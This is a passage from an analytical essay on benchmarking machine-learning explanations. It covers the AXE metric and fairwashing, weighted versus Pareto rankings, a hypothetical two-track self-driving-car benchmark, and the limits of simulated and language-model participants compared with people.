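AXE did well in a test of *fairwashing*, the use of explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair. Rawal and colleagues built lending and criminal justice models that decided by sex or race but could make LIME or SHAP attribute their decisions to a harmless feature. AXE scored the accurate explanations above the misleading ones in all ten comparisons. Of two metrics based on disturbing the inputs, one failed in three comparisons and the other in seven.

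AXE gives a less reassuring result for the car with two detectors. When both detect an obstacle, the explanation "camera" gets full marks because the car braked all the other times the camera detected something. "Radar" gets full marks for the same reason. So AXE's score reflects sufficiency here, and it does not show that the car would still have braked if only one of them had detected the obstacle.

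Suppose the car also has a dashboard light that comes on whenever either detector reports an obstacle. The light is in the dataset, but the braking software never reads it. Suppose too that four situations are equally common: no detection, camera only, radar only, and both. An explanation that always names the light predicts the output every time. One that names a detector that fired is right in three situations, but when neither fired it has to name a silent one. The car brakes in half of the situations where a given detector is silent, so that prediction is right half the time, and the expected score is 87.5%. When only one feature is allowed, AXE therefore gives a higher score to the explanation that names the light, even though the model doesn't use it.

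The same thing could happen with fairwashing. The harmless features in Rawal and colleagues' test predicted the models' decisions much less accurately than sex or race did, with AXE scores of 0.68 to 0.77 against at least 0.95. A feature almost perfectly correlated with race would probably have passed.

AXE also, by design, does not account for what the model would do with inputs unlike its data. If the two detectors always agreed in the dataset, AXE could not distinguish a car that brakes when either detector fires from one that brakes only when both do. An engineer preparing for a broken camera needs to know which kind of car it is, and has to find out by switching the camera off.

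AXE uses only the size of the attributions, not their signs, so it cannot settle the disagreement about bankruptcy either. Rawal and colleagues show the same problem in a diabetes prediction, where the patient's body mass index counts against the diagnosis according to SHAP and in favour of it according to Integrated Gradients. AXE scores SHAP at 1.0 and Integrated Gradients at 0.8, but reversing every sign in both would leave the scores unchanged.

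None of this makes AXE a bad metric, since someone who only wants to predict the car's braking in ordinary traffic is right to watch the light. But although AXE doesn't need a reference explanation, it still treats an explanation as a claim that its top features predict the output well across the data.

### Where the user's purpose enters

Premise 3 says that no explanation has a correct answer independent of users. For faithfulness, this is false once somebody has fixed the question, as in the case of the thermometer that corrects a distance sensor. For example, correcting only the loan applicant's utilization would lower the score by 4, even if the lender would rather talk about inquiries.

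Facts about the model can rule out some explanations even before anyone chooses which question to ask. "Wipers" scores worst on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so an engineer with either question can reject it as an explanation of why the car braked. But the facts leave "camera" and "radar" tied, and in Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model, three explanations each win on a different metric. Faithfulness without a stated purpose therefore gives at best a partial ranking.

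The user's purpose determines which claim to test, but the user's approval of the result doesn't affect whether the claim is correct. Whoever chooses the question can still influence the outcome. A lender that wanted to keep utilization out of its notices could do so by ranking reasons by their Shapley shares, and every share it calculated would be correct.

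## How to design a benchmark without a common answer key

Yang and colleagues denied that explanations have a common ground truth, but they still wanted a benchmark. Their proposal has three tiers, which run from the most basic need to the highest: generalizability, fidelity and persuasibility. For a given task, each tier keeps its data, users and metrics fixed. The three scores $G$, $F$ and $P$ then go into an overall result, for which they suggest a weighted sum:

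$$Q = w_G\,G + w_F\,F + w_P\,P$$

The weights depend on the application and the users. Yang and colleagues expect developers to care more about the two lower tiers and end users to care more about the top one.

Specifying the users solves part of the problem, because a persuasibility score then applies to a stated group doing a stated task. Combining the tiers in a weighted sum is a worse idea. Yang and colleagues describe each tier as a foundation for the one above, but in a sum, a high score in the top tier can offset a low score in a lower one. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for generalizability, 0.3 for fidelity and 0.5 for persuasibility, and two explanations both score 5 for generalizability. One scores 2 for fidelity and 9 for persuasibility, and the other scores 9 and 4. The totals are 6.1 and 5.7, so the less faithful explanation ranks higher because it is more persuasive. Requiring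 a minimum fidelity score would prevent this and better fit the idea of a foundation.

The framework gives weights to tiers, not to groups of users, so engineers and drivers would have separate totals. Anyone who wants a single leaderboard has to average them. In the earlier invented example, engineers gave a detailed trace 9 and a one-sentence explanation 4, while drivers gave them 2 and 8. The trace ranked first only if engineers had more than about 55% of the weight. Raising their share from 50% to 60% would reverse the ranking without any change to the explanations, the model or any user's score.

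### Ranking without weights

The simplest alternative is to publish one ranking per group without combining them. Engineers can use the engineers' ranking, and nobody has to weigh their needs against those of drivers. This is enough when each group can have its own explanation.

If everyone has to share one explanation, a designer could rank explanations by *worst-group score*, the lowest score any group gives. The trace's lowest score is 2 and the sentence's is 4, so the sentence wins. The rule makes sense when a low score means danger for somebody, but it still compares engineers' scores with drivers' scores. If the engineers had marked more harshly, giving the trace 4 instead of 9 and the sentence 1 instead of 4, they would still prefer the trace, but the trace would now win by 2 to 1.

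A third rule ranks one explanation above another only if the first is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Harsh marking by a group doesn't affect the ranking, because the rule uses only the order within each group. The rule doesn't rank the trace and the sentence relative to each other, but the combination of a spoken sentence and a stored trace, which scored 10 and 9, ranks above both.

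Schuff and colleagues build leaderboards from this rule, which economists call Pareto efficiency, but apply it to measures of quality instead of groups. All systems that no other system beats under this rule share first place. Those systems are then removed and the procedure is repeated to find second place, and so on.

This way of ranking leaves many systems tied. If the scores of $k$ groups were unrelated, one of two explanations would win in every group with probability $2^{1-k}$, which is 50% for two groups and about 3% for six. Real groups agree more than that, but a benchmark with many groups could easily put nearly every system in first place. Schuff and colleagues tried their method on 15 question-answering systems with six human measures, including usability, mental effort and completion time. Eight systems shared first place, including an artificial one that paired random answers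 with the correct supporting facts. A bad system can therefore share first place, so a benchmark that ranks this way also needs minimum standards.

### Choices in order

A designer who gives up the common answer key has to make five choices, and the order matters because each one depends on those before it:

1. Name the user group, the task and the question that the explanation should answer.
2. Check faithfulness under a stated specification.
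3. Score what people in the group do with the explanation.
4. Report how much they differ from one another.
5. Validate any cheaper substitute against people before using it.

A hypothetical benchmark for the self-driving car can illustrate what this involves. Its time limits, pass mark and results are made up.

It has two tracks:

| | Engineer track | Driver track |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Engineers who maintain planning software | Licensed drivers with an hour's training on the car |
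| Situation | At a desk with the car's logs, 30 minutes per case | In a simulator with the car moving, two seconds per answer |
| Task | Find a planted fault | Predict the car's next manoeuvre |
| Question | Which component caused the stop, and why? | What will the car do next? |
| Score | Correct cause, and time taken | Correct predictions in time |

The two tracks differ in purpose and available time as well as occupation, because purpose and time are the best-supported reasons people want different explanations. One person could take part in both tracks. A designer should add a third track, perhaps for passengers, only if a pilot study suggests that it would rank the explanations differently.

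### A faithfulness check that both tracks share

Before any people take part, every explanation method has to pass the same test. Each method names up to three objects as the reason the planner braked. The simulator then re-renders the scene twice. In one version it removes all the named objects, and the planner should no longer brake. In the other it removes everything except the named objects, and the planner should still brake. A method passes if both results hold in at least 90% of the test scenes.

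The two versions test necessity and sufficiency together, so an explanation that names only one of two obstacles fails if the other would have stopped the car anyway. The limit of three prevents a method from naming everything in the scene in order to pass. "The car is keeping you safe" fails because it names nothing the simulator could remove.

The specification must also state which part of the car it covers. In one of CW-Net's road tests, the emergency system stopped the car for a cyclist whom the planner had not taken into account. "A cyclist" would correctly explain the whole car's behaviour but not the planner's. The check would not work for the other road test, in which the planner responded to a stopped vehicle that did not exist, because a simulator cannot remove an object that isn't in the scene. For such cases, the designers would need a way to switch off the concept inside the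 planner and see whether it still brakes.

The shared check covers only a claim that both groups rely on. A detailed trace contains many other claims, and the engineer track could include tests for them.

### Scoring engineers and drivers

On the engineer track, the organisers know the right answer because they planted the fault. They might train one planner on data with mislabelled vehicles and another on data with most of the cyclists removed. An engineer who names the wrong cause scores zero, however quickly they answer.

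Correctness and time should stay separate. Suppose that with explanation A, engineers solve 12 of 20 cases and need 10 minutes on average for those, and that with explanation B they solve 16 and need 16 minutes. If one counts each unsolved case as the full 30 minutes, the averages are

$$\text{A} = \frac{12 \times 10 + 8 \times 30}{20} = 18.0, \qquad \text{B} = \frac{16 \times 16 + 4 \times 30}{20} = 18.8$$

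A scores better on this measure, although B helped engineers find four more faults. A may suit someone who repairs cars that have already stopped safely, but someone who has to approve the car for the road will surely prefer B.

On the driver track, a late answer counts as wrong. The benchmark therefore needs no separate rule that explanations be concise, because drivers who need a minute to read a trace will answer too late. A short explanation also fails if it leaves drivers unsure what the car will do.

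The organisers should report ordinary scenes and scenes with a planner fault separately. A single average would overrate a driver who always expects the car to behave correctly and so misses every fault. Liao and colleagues similarly suggest testing directly whether people who take advice from a model can tell from the explanation that the model's prediction is uncertain.

Both tracks need a control group that gets no explanation. The results might look like this:

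| | Faithfulness check | Engineers: faults found | Drivers: ordinary scenes | Drivers: faulty scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | 40% | 95% | 20% |
| Detailed trace | Pass | 75% | 90% | 15% |
| One sentence | Pass | 55% | 95% | 60% |
| Sentence, with the trace stored for later | Pass | 75% | 95% | 60% |
| "The car is keeping you safe" | Fail | – | – | – |

The combination is at least as good as every other row in every column, so it ranks first without any need to weight the columns. The trace and the sentence remain unranked relative to each other. The trace leaves drivers slightly worse off than no explanation, which an average over both groups would hide.

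Predicting a manoeuvre is still a simplified task, because a driver who correctly expects the car to ignore a cyclist may not brake in time. The organisers would therefore have to let some participants take over the car in the simulator and check that the explanations rank in the same order.

### Differences within a track

An average can combine people who use an explanation well with people who can't use it at all. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, gave 20 crowd workers attributions from LIME and asked whether a model's output would go up if one feature increased. The workers were right 69.4% of the time. Their accuracy varied more than that of workers with other explanations, and Chen and colleagues believe this is because many of them, but not all, learned how to use LIME's numbers. If those who learned were always right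 and the rest guessed, about 39% had learned:

$$s + 0.5(1 - s) = 0.694 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx 0.39$$

The real split was probably less clean. But a carmaker would want to know whether a display that raises the average helps every driver a little or two drivers in five a lot. If it helps two in five, the other three might need a training session or a different display.

The organisers could publish the full spread of individual scores. If each participant also does some scenes without an explanation, the organisers can report how many people scored worse with an explanation than without one.

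### When people disagree with the answer key

Running both tracks takes time, so developers will look for a quick score they can compute every day. They need to test that score against people in the same group, and HotpotQA shows why. HotpotQA is a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia passages and pick out the supporting sentences as an explanation. It ranks systems by how well their answers and sentences overlap with those from human annotators.

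Schuff and colleagues asked 75 crowd workers to judge ten systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones. One artificial system returned the reference answers and sentences, so it ranked first on every automatic score. But people rated seven of the ten real systems as more usable than this one. Only five people judged each system, so the exact order isn't reliable, but the result still casts doubt on whether developers should aim to match the answer key.

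Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. When Schuff and colleagues moved a 12-month window across the submission dates, the correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the human ratings fell from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Each window contained few systems, so other causes are possible. Whatever the cause, validating a proxy once isn't enough, and a proxy that works for engineers needs a separate test with drivers.

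A benchmark can report several scores without averaging them, so that readers see where the rankings differ and where one system comes first on every score. S2G-large was fourth among the real systems by the leaderboard's main score, third by people's ratings and last by a score for how well explanations match answers. FE2H on ALBERT was the best real system by every criterion that Schuff and colleagues tried.

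### Simulated users

A more ambitious shortcut is to replace the people. In the method of Chen and colleagues, which they call SimEvals, a machine learning model takes the participant's place:

1. Write a large set of questions that contain exactly what a participant would see, including the explanation, together with the right answers.
2. Train a separate model, the *agent*, for each explanation method.
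3. Test each agent on new questions. Its accuracy measures how much useful information the explanation contains.

Chen and colleagues compared agents with crowd workers on two tasks of their own. One was the question about whether the output would rise. The other was to detect an error in a model's training data, in which someone had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age. Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested a GAM, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table gives accuracy for the agents with the most data and for the people:

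| | Output rises: agents | Output rises: people | Data error: agents | Data error: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

When agents did much better with one explanation than another, people did too. Small differences did not carry over to people. On the first task, agents did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, but people did slightly worse.

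In the table, LIME was significantly better than SHAP for predicting the output but significantly worse for finding the data error. All the participants were crowd workers, and the scores measured accuracy rather than preference. A ranking can therefore reverse when only the task changes, which is a good reason to begin with the task rather than a list of professions.

Agents are better at ruling out explanations than at choosing the best one. If an agent cannot find the answer in an explanation after 1,000 examples, a person probably won't either, unless they know something that the agent doesn't. But an agent's success doesn't show that people will find the answer, since an agent never gets tired or bored.

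*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tried the method on the job of reviewing online purchases for fraud. Professional analysts had done this job with the help of one of three explanation methods, and none of the methods had improved their decisions compared with seeing only the fraud model's score. The simulated analysts showed no significant improvement either. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two small studies can both fail to detect an effect. On individual purchases, the simulated analysts' decisions predicted the real analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's score did.

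### Language models as participants

A language model can read an explanation and answer a questionnaire without special training, so it needs less preparation than an agent. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven language models to repeat a study of causal and counterfactual explanations. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but the results depended on which model was used and whether it could see its earlier answers.

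*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) compared 14 language models with the people in five published studies. Each study had its own measure and its own purpose: improving a model, teaching people something, helping them rely on a model when they should, recommending actions, or getting them to use a system. The language models' rankings of explanations had an average correlation of 0.65 with the human rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

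That number is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions. With three conditions and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so a model that ranked at random would score 0.5 or more half the time. In the teaching study, the human averages were close together, at 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, so the ranking that the models had to match may itself be partly due to chance. The best agreement, 0.76, came from a study that asked people how likely they were to watch a recommended film. A misleading explanation could raise that stated intention as easily as a true one.

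Kenny and colleagues give a useful condition for when simulated users will get an order right. Let $\mu_i$ be the human average for explanation $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ the error of the simulated average. The order of two explanations is safe if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

Suppose drivers predict the car's behavior correctly 60% of the time with the sentence and 50% with the trace. If simulated drivers score 20 points too high with the sentence and 25 points too high with the trace, they get 80% and 75%, so the sentence still ranks first. If they score 35 points too high with the trace, they get 85% with it, and the trace ranks first instead.

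This could easily happen on the driver track. A language model can process several pages of trace far faster than a person can, so it would overestimate the trace much more than the sentence. The engineer track has no two-second limit and might suit simulated users better, but the evidence for that isn't strong. In the study on improving a model, 12 of the 14 language models agreed with the human ranking more than they disagreed, but two of the Claude models scored −0.5.

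Collecting more answers from a language model doesn't fix this kind of error. Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with 100 samples because that many reproduced, on average, 93.4% of the orderings found in all of a model's answers. The model's ranking is nearly stable by then, but it may still differ from the human one. The researchers recommend simulated users to complement user studies, and suggest testing the shortlisted methods on people.

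Other recent tests also suggest caution. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate the behaviour of 30 people. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning, the models' answers differed notably from people's. They advise validating a model against human responses for every new application. A designer who follows this advice still has to run a user study, although one study might justify many later simulations.

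It is especially doubtful that simulated users can show how much people within a group disagree. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists a study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) that compared 3,200 people from 16 identity groups with language models told to answer as members of those groups. According to the study's title, such models can "misportray and flatten identity groups". If simulated drivers all respond in much the same way, a benchmark could show near-perfect agreement when real drivers agree less.

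A more modest use of simulated participants avoids most of these problems. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 simulated participants and checks whether they interpret a study's questions as the researcher meant them. People then answer the corrected questions. For the driver track, this check might reveal that "What will the car do next?" is ambiguous when the car is about to brake and then turn. *UXAgent* (2025) reports similar experiences with website tests, where five researchers found simulated participants "not like real humans" but still very helpful for improving a study's design.

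### What practitioners miss in automated scores

Many developers let a language model or a formula grade each explanation instead of simulating users. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine researchers and practitioners, five of them from large technology companies. Those from industry nearly always used automated judges for generated text because they had no time for human annotation. One academic had people annotate a small subset and compared the results with the automated scores for the rest.

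The participants mainly complained that they could not tell what a score meant or whether to trust it. One wanted the system to show how it had arrived at the score. Another stressed that what counts as good depends on the task. Because their datasets were large, the participants usually checked only a sample of the explanations, which one called "not very satisfactory".

Hossain and colleagues examined three automated scores for explanations of answers about pictures. *Visual Fidelity* is the share of an explanation's visual claims that the picture supports. *Contrastiveness* measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. *Concept Attribution* is the share of relevant objects in the picture that the explanation mentions. In one example, a model answered that the relationship between a cow and a sheep was symbiosis, when the correct answer was competition.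 Its explanation scored 1.00 for Concept Attribution because it mentioned both animals, 0.33 for Visual Fidelity and 0.48 for Contrastiveness. Another explanation got a perfect score for Contrastiveness even though the model wrongly answered that two solutions had the same concentration.

The scores may still be sound despite these results, since an explanation can strongly support a wrong answer. But none of the three tests whether the model used the objects its explanation mentions, or whether the explanation helps anyone. They belong in a benchmark only as descriptions of the text, if at all.

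The interface that Hossain and colleagues built lets people filter explanations by score and see the evidence behind each one. In ten minutes, 16 participants flagged an average of 2.4 suspicious explanations or scores with it, compared with 1.7 in a spreadsheet-like display, though nobody checked independently whether the flagged cases were real problems. The organisers of the driving benchmark could easily do something similar by publishing a sample of scenes with the explanations, the results of the faithfulness check and participants' answers, so that users can examine some of the cases behind a percentage.

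### Cost and comparability

The obvious objection to all this is that an answer key costs almost nothing to reuse, while every new explanation method needs new participants. A common rule of thumb gives the number of independent answers needed per explanation for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two success rates that average $p$:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 400 answers for each explanation. Testing ten explanations and a control group on two tracks would therefore take 8,800 answers. If the faithfulness check and simulated users narrowed the ten explanations to three, the total would fall to 3,200. The driver track is feasible because a driver can answer questions about many scenes in an hour, although several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people.

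Companies are unlikely to lend a benchmark hundreds of engineers, so the engineer track has to rely on a small sample. With 24 answers per explanation, it could reliably detect a difference such as 80% against 40%, but not a difference of ten percentage points. It could therefore identify explanations that help engineers a great deal, and its organisers should report differences too small to detect reliably as ties. They could also run this track once a year instead of for every submission. Schuff and colleagues similarly propose regular human tests of a subset of the systems on a leaderboard.

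Screening may eliminate an explanation that people would have found useful. Adding one or two randomly chosen rejected explanations to each user study would show how often that happens.

Explanation methods remain comparable under separate tracks, contrary to the other half of the objection. Within a track they are fully comparable, because every method is tested on the same scenes, with the same kind of participants and the same control group. The faithfulness check is the same for all methods. Across tracks, one method can still beat another by doing at least as well in every track.

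In the invented results, the sentence raises drivers' success in faulty scenes by 40 points, and the trace raises engineers' success by 35. The benchmark still can't determine which of these different kinds of gain is worth more, and a common answer key would only hide that judgment in its choice of reference explanations. A carmaker that can afford only one of the two displays can apply its own weights to the published scores, and a regulator can then ask why it chose those weights.
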